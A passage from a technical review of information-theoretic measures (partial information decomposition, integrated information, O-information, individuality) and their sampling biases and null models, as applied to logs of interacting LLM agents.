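Emergence capacity treats the agents' joint future as a single target, so it does not show whether the information ends up in one agent, in both, or only in their combination. Mediano and colleagues developed integrated information decomposition to make these distinctions. At each of two times, information can be redundant, unique to agent 1, unique to agent 2 or synergistic, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts. For example, if information is unique to agent 1 now and redundant at the next step, agent 1 has kept it and agent 2 has copied it. Ordinary mutual information and the earlier decomposition provide 15 equations for the 16 parts, so analysts must again define one part separately, usually the information that is redundant at both times.

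The 16 parts explain an odd feature of older measures of integrated information, which neuroscientists have used in research on consciousness. One such measure takes what a pair reveals about its joint future and subtracts what each member reveals about its own:

**Φ = I(X1,X2;X1′,X2′) − I(X1;X1′) − I(X2;X2′)**

If two agents permanently keep the same bit, Φ is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The first term contains all 16 parts once. Six of these also appear in exactly one of the subtracted terms, so they cancel. The information that is redundant at both times appears in both subtracted terms, so it is left with a minus sign. The remaining nine parts keep their plus signs; seven involve synergy at one or both times, and two are transfers of unique information between the agents. Φ is negative when the information that is redundant at both times is larger than these nine parts combined.

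Mediano and colleagues define a revised measure that adds the lasting redundancy back. They estimate this redundancy as the smallest of the four mutual information values between one agent's present state and one agent's next state. The locked pair then scores 0. If each agent in the locked pair also holds a second bit, and only the parity of the two second bits persists, Φ is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and the revised score is 1. Two independent agents that each remember their own coin score 0 on both versions, because neither coin predicts the other. In this respect the revised measure is better than the corrected practical criterion, which gives the independent agents one bit of emergence when the macro signal is the list of both coins.

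A positive Φ can have several causes. Mediano and colleagues compare three pairs that all have a Φ of 1 bit. In each pair, the present bits are independent coin flips.

| What determines the next bits | The one part that is not zero |
|---|---|
| Agent 2 repeats agent 1's present bit | Unique to agent 1, then unique to agent 2 |
| Agent 1 outputs the XOR of both present bits | Synergistic, then unique to agent 1 |
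| The parity of the two bits persists | Synergistic at both times |

The pair in the top row only passes a message along and does not combine any information.

Transfer entropy, a common measure of influence between two recorded series, has a similar ambiguity. It is the information that agent 1's present state adds about agent 2's next state once agent 2's present state is known. It is 1 bit whether agent 2 copies agent 1's random bit or outputs the XOR of both agents' bits. If agent 1 keeps a bit that agent 2 copies, that bit can count both as agent 1's memory and as a transfer to agent 2. Mediano and colleagues looked for this overlap in 1,053 data sets from biological, physical, social and simulated systems. Within a data set, variables with more memory also tended to have more transfer, with an average correlation of 0.17. When they controlled for the duplicated information, the average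 correlation fell to almost exactly zero.

### Organisms, colonies and their surroundings

All these measures assume that the analyst already knows what the parts are and which of them belong to the group. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, try to avoid that assumption. Their approach is meant for cases such as ant colonies and viruses, where the individual can't be identified by a membrane or by the ability to reproduce. They propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. On this view, individuality comes in degrees, and one individual can contain others.

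The analyst divides everything in the record into a system S and an environment E. If the system is one agent, the environment includes the other agents and any shared memory. The two sources are the present states of the system and the environment, and the target is the system's next state, S′. Krakauer and colleagues define three quantities:

Organismal individuality: A* = I(S;S′) = Red + Un(S)

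Colonial individuality: A = I(S;S′|E) = Syn + Un(S)

Environmental determination: nC = I(E;S′|S) = Syn + Un(E)

A* gives the system credit for everything its present state reveals about its next state, even if the environment reveals the same thing. A gives it credit only for what it adds once the environment is known. Subtracting one from the other cancels the unique information:

**A* − A = Red − Syn**

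This is again the balance between redundancy and synergy, with the agent and its surroundings as the sources. All three quantities are ordinary or conditional mutual information, so they do not require a redundancy function. A preprint of the theory, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), has compatible formulas, but its closing discussion reverses the sign by describing A* − A as high when synergy is high.

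Four simple agents show how the measures behave. Except in the first row, the environment's bit is a fresh coin flip at each step.

| The agent's next bit | A* | A | nC | A* − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bit that it and its environment both always hold | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| The XOR of its own bit and the environment's | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Its own private bit, which it keeps | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The environment's present bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

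The locked copy in the first row has the maximum organismal individuality for one bit and no colonial individuality, while the XOR-driven agent in the second row has the reverse. Krakauer and colleagues interpret redundancy with the environment as adaptation, because a well-adapted organism carries information about its surroundings. They associate synergy with microbes and other life forms that regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings.

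Redundancy therefore counts towards one kind of individuality, although by Riedl and Rosas's criterion it does not make a group emergent on its own. The two positions are compatible because they concern different candidates for individuality. A locked copy can be a persistent individual because of its redundancy, and can for the same reason contribute nothing new to a larger individual.

To test whether two agents form one individual, one can move the second agent from the environment into the system and recompute the measures. A* and A never fall when the system grows, so Krakauer and colleagues look for a rise in individuality together with a fall in environmental determination. Adding the other half of a locked pair leaves A* at 1, so the second copy is superfluous. Joining the XOR-driven agent with the agent that supplies its environment's bit raises A* from 0 to 1 and lowers nC from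 1 to 0, which suggests that the two belong together. For two unrelated agents that each remember their own coin flip, A* rises from 1 to 2, but nC is zero throughout, so there is no reason to join them. However, an agent that only repeats another's random bits also passes this test when the two are joined, even though there is no synergy.

A large group has many possible boundaries to test with this procedure. Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, notes that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2^n − 2 ways, which is 1,022 for ten agents. Bourrat proposes a more pragmatic criterion, by which a collection counts as an individual if treating it as one lets us make a prediction with fewer resources, and if the reduction allows predictions that would otherwise be out of reach. By this standard, ten locked copies are a better candidate than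 the parity group. One copy's log is enough to predict all ten, whereas the parity takes all ten logs to compute and does not predict any agent's behaviour.

Krakauer's measures also depend on which states occur in the record. Suppose a shared file contains one bit that never changes during a run, and an agent outputs whatever the file contains. Another agent ignores the file but holds the same bit in its own memory from the start. Over many runs with different starting bits, both agents produce the same logs as the locked copy, with an A* of 1 and an nC of 0. Yet editing the file would change only the first agent's output. Similarly, in Krakauer and colleagues' own simulation, a system that follows an environment with a memory can have high organismal individuality and low environmental determination.

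Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025), in *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, object to this dependence on observed states. They instead intervene first, as Yang, Wang and Zhang also do, by giving the system and the environment independent random states. The agent that reads the file then gets its 1 bit entirely from the environment, and the agent with its own memory gets it entirely from itself. Coupled copies that work from a shared memory could easily be like the agent that reads the file, and an analyst with only their ordinary logs would mistake them for independent individuals.

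## Why different decompositions give different answers

Emergence capacity and the corrected practical criterion both need a redundancy function. Depending on which function is used, two agents that never interact can score 1 bit of synergy or none. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 proposed measures and find no consensus on the best one. Four methods are enough to show why the measures disagree.

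### Four ways to fix the missing quantity

The technical name of Williams and Beer's redundancy function is minimum specific information. Specific information is what a source gives about a single outcome y of the target:

I(X;Y=y) = Σ p(x|y) log2 [p(y|x) / p(y)]

The function averages the smaller amount over all outcomes:

**Red = Σ p(y) min[I(X1;Y=y), I(X2;Y=y)]**

Williams and Beer compare the sources outcome by outcome because two sources can give equal amounts of information on average but about different outcomes, as in the fault-finding example.

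Minimum mutual information (MMI) skips this comparison and uses the averages:

**Red = min[I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y)]**

MMI is easy to compute, and Riedl and Rosas describe it as a common choice. It suits Gaussian (bell-curve) variables. For other variables it is an upper limit on redundancy, since two sources cannot share more information than the less informative one has. It is also an upper limit on synergy, because Red − Syn is the same for every redundancy function, so more redundancy means more synergy.

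Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, start from unique information instead. Their measure has the name BROJA, after the initials of its five authors. Suppose that a person can read only one agent's log and must choose an action whose reward depends on the target. Agent 1 has unique information if there is some decision of this kind in which a reader of its log can expect to earn more than a reader of agent 2's log. The answer depends on how each agent separately relates to the target, and not on how the agents relate to each other. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore consider every joint distribution Q that preserves each agent's own relation to the target, and choose the one in which agent 1 adds the least to agent 2:

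**Un1 = min over Q of I_Q(X1;Y|X2)**

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure*, define synergy directly, using an idea from data privacy. They ask how much someone could publish about the target without revealing anything about any single source:

**Syn = max over V of I(V;Y)**

Here V is any signal the publisher can compute from both sources, with or without added noise, that is statistically independent of X1 and of X2 separately.

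### Two agents that never interact

Two agents each keep a private random bit and never interact. When the target is their joint next state, which is equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11, they form a divided pair.

If the next state is 00, knowing agent 1's bit raises the probability of that state from 1/4 to 1/2, which is 1 bit of specific information. The same holds for agent 2's bit and for the other three states, so minimum specific information gives 1 bit of redundancy. MMI also gives 1 bit, because each agent's mutual information with the next state is 1 bit. Under both measures, neither agent has unique information, and the remaining bit counts as synergy.

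BROJA gives the opposite result. The target lists both bits, so only one joint distribution preserves each agent's relation to it, and BROJA's minimization has only that candidate. Agent 1's unique information is therefore I(X1;Y|X2), which is 1 bit. Agent 2 also has 1 bit of unique information, and there is no redundancy or synergy. Synergistic disclosure agrees with MMI, because a publisher can announce whether the two bits match without revealing either one, and the announcement carries 1 bit about the next state.

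It is odd to deny that agent 1 has unique information, since a person who bets on its next bit will always win with agent 1's log but only half the time with agent 2's. But Finn and Lizier, whose work Liardi and colleagues review, argue that even independent sources can rule out some of the same outcomes. If the next state is 00, agent 1's bit excludes 10 and 11 and agent 2's excludes 01 and 11, so both exclude 11. Rosas and colleagues defend their 1 bit of synergy as a capacity of the two sources. Two coins have 1 bit of synergy about whether they match. Anyone who knows both coins can work out whether they match, so on their view the synergy about the pair of coins should be at least 1 bit.

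That defence makes sense for a capacity, but an emergence-capacity test is supposed to detect something about the group. With MMI, the synergy of two independent agents that never interact equals the smaller of their two memories. If each agent repeats its last bit nine times in ten and otherwise switches, the score is 0.53 bits. BROJA gives zero however good the memories are, because its parts add up across unrelated subsystems, as Bertschinger and colleagues prove. A positive score under MMI or minimum specific information may therefore show only that each agent remembers its own past.

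The score for copies can also depend on how alike they are. Suppose both agents still keep their bits, but the bits match in nine runs out of ten because the agents started from similar inputs. MMI now gives 0.47 bits of synergy, and it gives zero if the bits always match. A test based on MMI would rank two dissimilar agents above two similar ones, even though neither pair interacts. This ranking agrees with the claim that copies lack synergy, but it results from how often the bits match, not from integration.

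BROJA avoids these false positives but, like the method of Yang and colleagues, does not detect the interaction when agent 2 keeps its bit and agent 1 outputs the XOR of both bits. Changing the redundancy function does not help, because this pair's joint next state is that of the pair that never interacts with its four outcomes relabelled. Relabelling does not affect any of the 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues compare, so each gives both pairs the same score. Distinguishing the pairs requires a different target, such as agent 1's next output.

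### Redundancy from the sources and from the mechanism

The measures agree more closely on the software release that needs two approvals, which is an AND gate. Minimum specific information, MMI and BROJA all divide the 0.81 bits of information that the two verdicts give about the release into 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy, with no unique information.

BROJA gets these numbers by constructing an alternative set of records. In it, both agents refuse half the time, both approve and a release follows a quarter of the time, and both approve without a release a quarter of the time. Each agent's verdicts have the same relation to the releases as in the real records, but the two agents' verdicts now always match, so together they give only 0.31 bits about the releases. The real verdicts give 0.5 bits more, which BROJA counts as synergy. Liardi and colleagues note the common criticism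 that BROJA can overestimate redundancy by introducing correlations between the sources that the real data lack.

Synergistic disclosure gives only 0.31 bits of synergy. The publisher's best option is to announce whether the verdicts differ. If they differ, there is no release, and if they match, there is a release half the time. The other 0.5 bits go to the part that corresponds to redundancy, although each agent alone has only 0.31 bits. The parts of this decomposition add up to the joint information, but they need not satisfy the equations for single sources. In this example, the balance changes sign, from −0.19 to +0.19.

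Since the verdicts are independent, the 0.31 bits of redundancy that the other three measures find are entirely mechanistic. For the two agents whose stored bits match in nine runs out of ten, by contrast, BROJA finds 0.53 bits of redundancy about their joint next state. This equals the mutual information between their bits, so all of it is source redundancy. The identity axiom requires redundancy to equal the mutual information between the two sources whenever the target is just a list of them. BROJA satisfies this axiom, while minimum specific information and MMI do not.

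The identity axiom conflicts with another plausible rule, that adding detail to the target should never reduce redundancy. The two verdicts have 0.31 bits of redundancy about the release. Adding both verdicts to the target makes it equivalent to the list of verdicts alone, because they determine the release. The axiom then requires zero redundancy, because the verdicts are independent. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, show that synergy under BROJA can also fall when detail is added to the target. Two random bits have 1 bit of synergy about their XOR, but none about a target that lists the XOR together with both bits.

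A more detailed log of a team of agents can make synergy disappear. For example, the BROJA decomposition may show synergy when the log records only whether two reviewers disagreed, but none when the log also records their verdicts.

### Axioms that cannot all hold

With three or more sources, some natural requirements conflict. Williams and Beer's axioms require that the order of the sources makes no difference, that a single source's redundancy is its mutual information with the target, and that adding a source never increases redundancy. Rauh and colleagues prove that no measure can satisfy these axioms and the identity axiom while keeping every part of the decomposition non-negative.

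The proof uses three random bits, here held by three agents, whose sum is always even. Any two bits are independent and determine the third. The target is the list of all three bits, which has an entropy of 2 bits. Any two of the bits determine this list, so the identity axiom gives every pair of agents zero redundancy. It also gives 1 bit of redundancy between each agent and the other two taken together, because those two determine its bit. These three parts add up to 3 bits, but the target has only 2, so another part must be negative.

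Liardi and colleagues describe a sharper version of this result that requires the identity axiom only for independent sources. The proof also assumes that relabelling the target makes no difference. They also find that an argument by Lyu and colleagues, based on consistency between a system and its subsystems, establishes the same conflict. That argument appears to derive a stronger contradiction, but its proof tacitly assumes that the parts are non-negative.

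Researchers must therefore allow negative parts, let the result depend on how they label the target, or accept that independent agents can be redundant about their own joint state. Some researchers allow negative parts and interpret them as misinformation, where a source makes the true outcome look less likely. Only three of the 19 measures in the review, including minimum specific information and MMI, guarantee non-negative parts for three or more sources, and all three attribute redundancy to agents that never interact. BROJA is defined only for two sources.

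Another conflict arises with just two agents. Ordinary mutual information obeys the chain rule, so an analyst can add up information about a complicated target piece by piece. Liardi and colleagues prove that no redundancy function can satisfy both Williams and Beer's axioms and a chain rule for the target. Suppose agent 1 keeps its random bit and agent 2 outputs the XOR of both agents' bits. If the analyst starts with agent 2's next output, there is no redundancy, because neither bit alone predicts the XOR. But once the XOR is known, each agent's bit determines the other, so the agents have 1 bit of redundancy about agent 1's next output. If the analyst starts with agent 1's next output, both steps give zero, so the total is 0 bits instead of 1. An analyst therefore cannot calculate redundancy about a group's next state by adding up results for one agent at a time.

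### How much the choice matters in practice

Riedl and Rosas reply that many of the measures agree in practical cases, and that researchers should choose between them according to the data and the question. Rosas and colleagues found some evidence of this agreement when they computed synergy for many randomly generated distributions. The results from minimum specific information, BROJA and two other measures correlated with each other at above 0.94, but those from synergistic disclosure correlated with the rest at only about 0.70.

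Minimum specific information, MMI and BROJA give the same answer whenever two sources have the same statistical relation to the target. Two copies of a model with the same prompt may well meet this condition if the target is a single outside outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests. The three measures also give the same answer for two Gaussian sources and a single Gaussian target.

Decompositions with non-negative parts also give the same answer when one source exactly repeats another, because they all assign the pair no unique information and no synergy. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses BROJA to detect steps in a model's reasoning that repeat earlier ones, but any of these decompositions would give the same result for identical steps.

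However, randomly generated distributions seldom have a target that just lists the sources. The joint next state of agents with good memories is close to such a list, so the high correlations are weak evidence about emergence capacity. The table gives the synergy, in bits, for five small systems.

| System | Minimum specific information | MMI | BROJA | Synergistic disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
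| XOR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Release with two approvals (AND) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Fault-finding | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Two agents that never interact | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An analyst can deal with this disagreement by computing synergy with both BROJA and MMI. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that BROJA gives the least synergy of any continuous, non-negative measure whose redundancy and unique information depend only on each source's own relation to the target. MMI gives the most. If both values are well above zero, after allowing for sampling error, the finding of synergy does not depend on which of these measures the analyst uses. If BROJA gives zero and MMI gives 1 bit, as for the agents that never interact, the finding does depend on that choice.

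### Groups too large for a full decomposition

The number of parts grows extremely fast with the number of agents because information can be redundant between groups as well as between individuals. With three agents, for example, one part is the information that can be obtained either from agent 1 alone or from agents 2 and 3 together, but not from agent 2 or agent 3 alone.

| Sources | Parts |
|---|---|
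| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 166 |
| 5 | 7,579 |

A decomposition with eight sources has more than 5 × 10^22 parts. Riedl and Rosas list several ways to avoid handling so many parts. One is to decompose every triplet of agents and combine the results. Ten agents form only 120 triplets, but analysing triplets, like analysing pairs, does not detect the parity of all ten agents.

Rosas and colleagues propose a reduced version of synergistic disclosure, the backbone decomposition, which has as many terms as there are sources. It measures how much information about the target can be disclosed without revealing anything about any individual agent, then about any pair, then any triplet, and so on. Each term is the amount lost when the protected groups grow by one member. In simulations of interacting magnetic spins, where all interactions between sources and target involved the same number of spins,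 only the term for that number was clearly above zero. But like the full version, the backbone decomposition reports synergy among agents that never interact. For ten such agents that each remember a coin flip, it counts 9 of the 10 bits about their joint next state as synergy.

Another approach is to compute a single summary number. The O-information of n variables is

**Ω = (n − 2) H(X1,…,Xn) + Σ [H(Xi) − H(all variables except Xi)]**

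A positive O-information means redundancy dominates, and a negative one means synergy does. Its formula contains only entropies, so it needs no redundancy function. It also treats all variables alike, with none singled out as the target. For three variables, it equals the balance Red − Syn, whichever variable is the target. It also distinguishes Williams and Beer's two three-source systems, which both had a balance of +1. It is +2 when every source copies the target bit and −2 when the target is the sources' parity.

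Redundancy and synergy can still cancel in a net measure. If each of the four variables contains one bit from the copy system and one from the parity system, the O-information is 2 − 2 = 0, the same as for four independent coin flips. Copies of a model that share a task and also coordinate could therefore score the same as independent agents.

Liardi and colleagues describe a recent framework that groups such quantities together as Shannon invariants. These are the combinations of parts that an analyst can compute from ordinary entropies and mutual information alone. Another example is the ratio

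**[I(X1;Y) + … + I(Xn;Y)] / I(X1,…,Xn;Y)**

This is the average number of agents that carry each bit of the group's information on their own. With the group's next state as the target, it is 10 for ten locked copies, 1 for ten strangers who remember their coins, and 0 for the group whose parity persists. Calculating it for ten agents requires only 11 mutual information values. Because it is an average, it doesn't distinguish the divided pair, where one agent carries each bit, from the mixed pair, where both agents carry one bit and neither carries the other; it is 1 for both pairs.

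## Estimating the quantities from logs and checking the estimates

The examples so far have used exact probabilities, but an analyst with a log must estimate them from counts. The analyst must first decide which features of the log to treat as variables. Either step can produce estimates of synergy that the agents do not have.

### From a log to a decomposition

Software that runs agents usually records a great deal. In multi-agent coding, for example, *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) points out that every message, read and write that goes through the software's tools is logged. A decomposition, however, needs just a few variables that each take only a few values.

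Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, carried out one such analysis from start to finish. Groups of ten agents played a guessing game. In each round every agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group then learned only whether its total was above or below a hidden number. The analysis of a pair of agents has six steps:

1. Choose the parts. Each agent is one part.
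2. Turn behaviour into symbols. Riedl subtracts an equal share of the hidden number from each guess. If the hidden number is 200, each agent's share is 20, so a guess of 25 becomes +5. Riedl then splits these values into low and high at the median.
3. Choose the target and the time lag. The target is both agents' symbols in the next round.
4. Estimate the probabilities. Two agents with two symbols each have 4 joint states, and therefore 16 possible transitions from one round to the next. A game of 15 rounds provides 14 transitions. Dividing the count of each transition by 14 gives the plug-in estimate of its probability.
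5. Decompose. The plug-in probabilities yield three mutual information values, a redundancy function gives the redundancy, and subtraction gives the synergy.
6. Compare with a null model. Riedl repeats the calculation on 200 shuffled versions of the data and subtracts the median result.

No published study appears to have applied all these steps to the logs of a deployed system. Several studies have analysed MoltBook, a social platform where every participant is an agent. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts over two million registered agents and compares their posts by wording and meaning. *MoltNet* (2026) follows 148,000 of the agents for a month, and *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) measures the overhead of coordination among them. None of these studies appears to separate redundancy from synergy.

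### How coding choices create or hide synergy

Riedl and Rosas stress that the theory does not determine which parts, target or time lag to use. They advise researchers to report at least one alternative for each, because the choice can change the result.

A coarse code can hide synergy. Suppose two agents each write a random whole number from 0 to 3, and a third agent acts only if both numbers are odd or both are even. The two numbers have 1 bit of synergy about that action. If the analyst codes each number as low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), the codes carry no information about the action, even together.

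Free text requires more judgement than numbers. An analyst could use types of action as the symbols. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026), for example, codes each step of a group's reasoning as an event such as a delegation, a revision or a contradiction. An analyst could instead extract claims. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break each message into single claims, and counts two claims as matching if the model scores their correspondence at 0.75 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. A third option is to convert messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and use clusters of embeddings as the symbols.

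All these methods make mistakes, which can make redundant information look synergistic. Suppose two agents always report a test result correctly, so that all their information about it is redundant. If the model that codes the messages misreads one report in ten, at random and independently for each agent, the coded reports have 0.21 bits of synergy, the same as if the agents had been wrong one time in ten. Different coding models also disagree. When Jiang and colleagues had three models score the same discussions for shared information, the correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.765 to 0.971. Coding the log with two different models would show how much the synergy estimate depends on the choice of model.

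Values computed from other values are synergistic by construction. In *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024) searched medical data on 1,684 Finns for highly synergistic sets of three variables. Of the 20 most synergistic sets, 18 contained a ratio, such as one type of fat as a share of the total. Agent logs contain many computed values, including total costs and the percentage of tasks finished, and a search for synergy that doesn't exclude them will find them first.

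The choice of time step can make unrelated agents appear synergistic. Suppose two such agents take turns flipping a fair coin, and the analyst fills in each agent's idle turns with its last symbol. At every step, one agent's symbol stays the same and the other's is random. The pair's present state then carries 0.5 bits of information about its next state, while each agent alone carries 0.19 bits. Synergy therefore exceeds redundancy by 0.12 bits under any redundancy function. The effect disappears if the analyst defines a step as a full round in which both agents act. The choice of lag also affects the estimate, since a lag of one round misses an agent that always responds two rounds later.

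Some methods avoid symbols. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses a language model to predict a person's next text with and without another person's earlier posts, and treats the improvement in prediction as transfer entropy. This method uses the full text, but it measures only information that the model can use. Like any transfer entropy, it also does not distinguish copying information from combining it.

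### Why small samples look synergistic

A small sample usually misses some rare outcomes, which makes a variable look more predictable than it is. The plug-in estimate of entropy is therefore too low on average. For a variable with K possible states and N observations, the shortfall is approximately

(K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

Mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). The joint entropy H(X,Y) has the most possible states and so the largest shortfall, and it enters with a minus sign. If the sources have a possible joint states, the target has b, and every combination can occur, the three shortfalls add up to an upward bias in the mutual information of

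**(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits**

For two agents with two symbols each, a and b are both 4, so the bias is 9/(2N ln 2), or about 6.5/N. With three symbols each, a and b are both 9, and the bias is about 46/N.

| Transitions | Bias with two symbols (bits) | Bias with three symbols (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.46 | formula fails |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 324 | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.0065 | 0.046 |

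At 14 transitions with three symbols, the formula gives a bias of 3.3 bits, which exceeds the 3.17-bit maximum for a target with nine states. The approximation assumes that each outcome occurs many times, but here 14 observations are spread over 81 possible transitions. If the agents choose among the three symbols at random and the observations are independent, an exact calculation gives an average estimate of 1.7 bits when the true value is zero, so an estimate from such a sample is useless. Even with two symbols, the exact bias at 14 transitions is 0.56 bits, somewhat more than the formula gives.

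Much of this bias appears as synergy. Each agent has only two states, so the bias of its mutual information with the target is 3/(2N ln 2). The two single-agent biases add up to 6/(2N ln 2), while the bias of the joint information is 9/(2N ln 2). Synergy minus redundancy equals the joint information minus the two single-agent values, so it is too high by 3/(2N ln 2), or 0.15 bits at 14 transitions, whatever the redundancy function. If the analyst uses MMI and the agents only flip coins, about 0.24 of the 0.46 bits appear as synergy, 0.09 as redundancy and the rest as unique information.

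Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance in simulated recordings of neurons, reported in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*. If the target has S possible values, each source has R, and there are N samples, the bias of synergy grows in proportion to S × R²/N, while the bias of redundancy grows at most in proportion to S × R/N. In some simulations redundancy was larger than synergy, but uncorrected estimates from small samples showed the reverse. With copies of a model, the same error would make agents that repeat the same information look integrated.

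Estimates of O-information have a similar bias. Gehlen and colleagues simulated three independent variables, whose true O-information is zero. With 50 possible values per variable and 10,000 observations, the average estimate was −3.11 bits, while the strongest possible synergy would give −5.64 bits. The bias was worst when there were fewer observations than possible joint states. It was much smaller for three identical variables, which take few joint states. For three purely synergistic variables, the estimates were biased towards redundancy instead of synergy.

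Consecutive rounds of one run also provide less evidence than the same number of independent rounds. If two unrelated agents each repeat their last symbol nine times in ten, 1,000 rounds provide only about as much evidence as 220 independent rounds on whether the agents are correlated. The formulas above are therefore optimistic for agents that change slowly.

### Correcting the bias

The Miller–Madow correction adds the expected shortfall back to each entropy estimate. This works well when the sample contains every possible state. With smaller samples, the analyst often does not know how many states are possible and counts only those that occur. For two agents that flip coins, a sample of 14 transitions contains on average only 9.5 of the 16 possible kinds, and the correction then removes about 0.14 bits of the 0.56-bit bias.

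The Jeffreys correction adds half a count to every possible transition before computing the probabilities. With two agents and two symbols, it adds 8 artificial counts to the 14 real ones. This makes the data look more random, which lowers the estimate of real information as well as spurious information. For example, suppose an analyst has pooled 16 transitions from pairs that never change state, four from each joint state. The plug-in estimate is 2 bits, which is correct, but the Jeffreys estimate is 0.79 bits.

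For O-information, Gehlen and colleagues derive a correction from the Miller–Madow formula. If each of three variables has K possible values, the correction simplifies to (K − 1)³/(2N ln 2). In simulations of independent variables with ten possible values each, matched to the size of the Finnish data, the average estimate was −0.377 bits before correction and −0.142 bits after. Because some bias remained, they also recommend simulating independent variables as a baseline.

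Lorenz and colleagues test two other corrections. The first recomputes the decomposition on half and a quarter of the data, fits a curve to the results against sample size, and extends it to an infinite sample. The second shuffles the target relative to the sources, so that any remaining information must be bias, and subtracts it. In large enough samples, the first method usually slightly overestimates synergy and the second slightly underestimates it, so a weighted combination of the two works best.

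They find that these corrections are reliable for discrete data when N is greater than 4 × S × R². For a pair of agents whose joint next state is the target, the threshold is 64 transitions with two symbols and 324 with three. Their simulated observations were independent, so a log of slowly changing agents would need more transitions. A game of 15 rounds is far below either threshold. Averaging the estimates from many short games can reduce random error but not bias. Pooling the games' counts before estimating also reduces bias, provided all the games follow the same probabilities.

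### What each null model keeps and destroys

After removing sampling bias, an analyst can look for the source of the remaining synergy by comparing the data with a null model. The null model lacks the structure of interest but should otherwise resemble the data.

The choice of null model matters because MMI and Williams and Beer's function both give 0.53 bits of synergy to two uncoupled agents that each repeat their last bit nine times in ten. This pair should not pass a test for integration, so a suitable null model must also score 0.53 bits.

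| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | Synergy in the null (bits) | Does the pair wrongly pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle identities within each round | The set of outputs in each round, and their total | Which agent produced which output | 0.43 | Yes |
| Shift one agent in time | Each agent's own sequence | The alignment between agents | 0.53 | No |
| Shuffle blocks of two rounds, jointly for both agents | The alignment within each round, and transitions inside blocks | Transitions between blocks | 0.14 | Yes |
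| Simulate uncoordinated agents with equal memory | Each agent's persistence | Any influence between agents | 0.53 | No |
| Simulate uncoordinated agents that flip coins | How often each output occurs | Memory and influence | 0 | Yes |

Shuffling identities mixes the two agents' sequences, so it removes much of each agent's memory. This null model helps test whether agents have stable roles, since a high score then depends on each agent behaving the same way over time. However, a persistent pair has stable individual behaviour without any coordination.

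Shuffling both agents' outputs jointly in two-round blocks keeps the outputs from each round together, but half of the transitions in the shuffled data are then between unrelated rounds. This destroys half of the evidence of each agent's memory. Longer blocks break fewer transitions, but the shuffled data still have less memory than the real data.

A time shift is the best of the three shuffles for this pair. It moves one agent's whole sequence by some number of rounds, which preserves each agent's dependence on its own past but removes any coordination between the two. The shift has to be longer than the period over which the agents could influence each other.

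Riedl's main text describes a time shift that preserves each agent's own dynamics, but the appendix describes shuffling blocks of rounds jointly. By the calculation above, a persistent pair would fail the first test and pass the second. Riedl also removes a linear time trend from each agent's guesses, but this does not remove persistence from one round to the next. As a further check, Riedl subtracts the guesses of simulated agents that always halve the remaining range after each hint. These agents are a more demanding null model because they reproduce the swings between too high and too low that the game causes in uncoordinated groups.

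The analyst can also run the same checks with BROJA. Under BROJA, the persistent pair's true synergy is zero, so with enough data its estimated synergy cannot exceed that of any null model.

### Common input and changing behaviour

A time shift has its own weakness, because it destroys all alignment between the agents, including alignment that comes from an outside source. Suppose a dispatcher program sends agent 1 a random bit in every round and sends agent 2 either the same bit or the opposite one, rarely switching between the two settings. Both agents repeat what they receive. Their present outputs together reveal the current setting, and so carry almost 1 bit of synergy about the next pair of outputs. Shifting one agent by a few rounds removes this synergy, so the pair passes the test although neither agent affects the other.

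Shared input can be implicit, such as a team label in the agents' prompts. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) look for groups of agents by measuring mutual information between their internal states, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. They warn that a high value can come from direct interaction, common input or a shared label. In one set of experiments, a language model read prompts describing several agents. Some prompts assigned the agents to teams but described them as interacting across team lines, and the model's internal states then followed the team labels more than the interactions. These agents were only characters in a text, but a label in the prompts of real agents could also be mistaken for interaction.

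If the log includes the shared input, the analyst can condition on it by decomposing the data separately for each input and averaging the results. In the dispatcher example, the agents' outputs do not vary once the analyst fixes the bits they receive, so no synergy remains. But conditioning divides the data into smaller samples, so with m equally common inputs, the first-order bias of the mutual information is m times as large. With 1,000 transitions, ten inputs raise the bias from 0.0065 to 0.065 bits, and full task descriptions may never repeat.

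Behaviour that changes during a run can have a similar effect. Suppose two uncoupled agents each approve nine proposals in ten during the first half of a run and one in ten during the second half. Within each half, every decision is an independent random draw. Over the whole run, however, the agents agree 82 per cent of the time and their decisions have 0.32 bits of mutual information. They also have 0.15 bits of apparent synergy about their joint next state, and changing the redundancy function does not help, since Williams and Beer's function, MMI and BROJA all give the same value.

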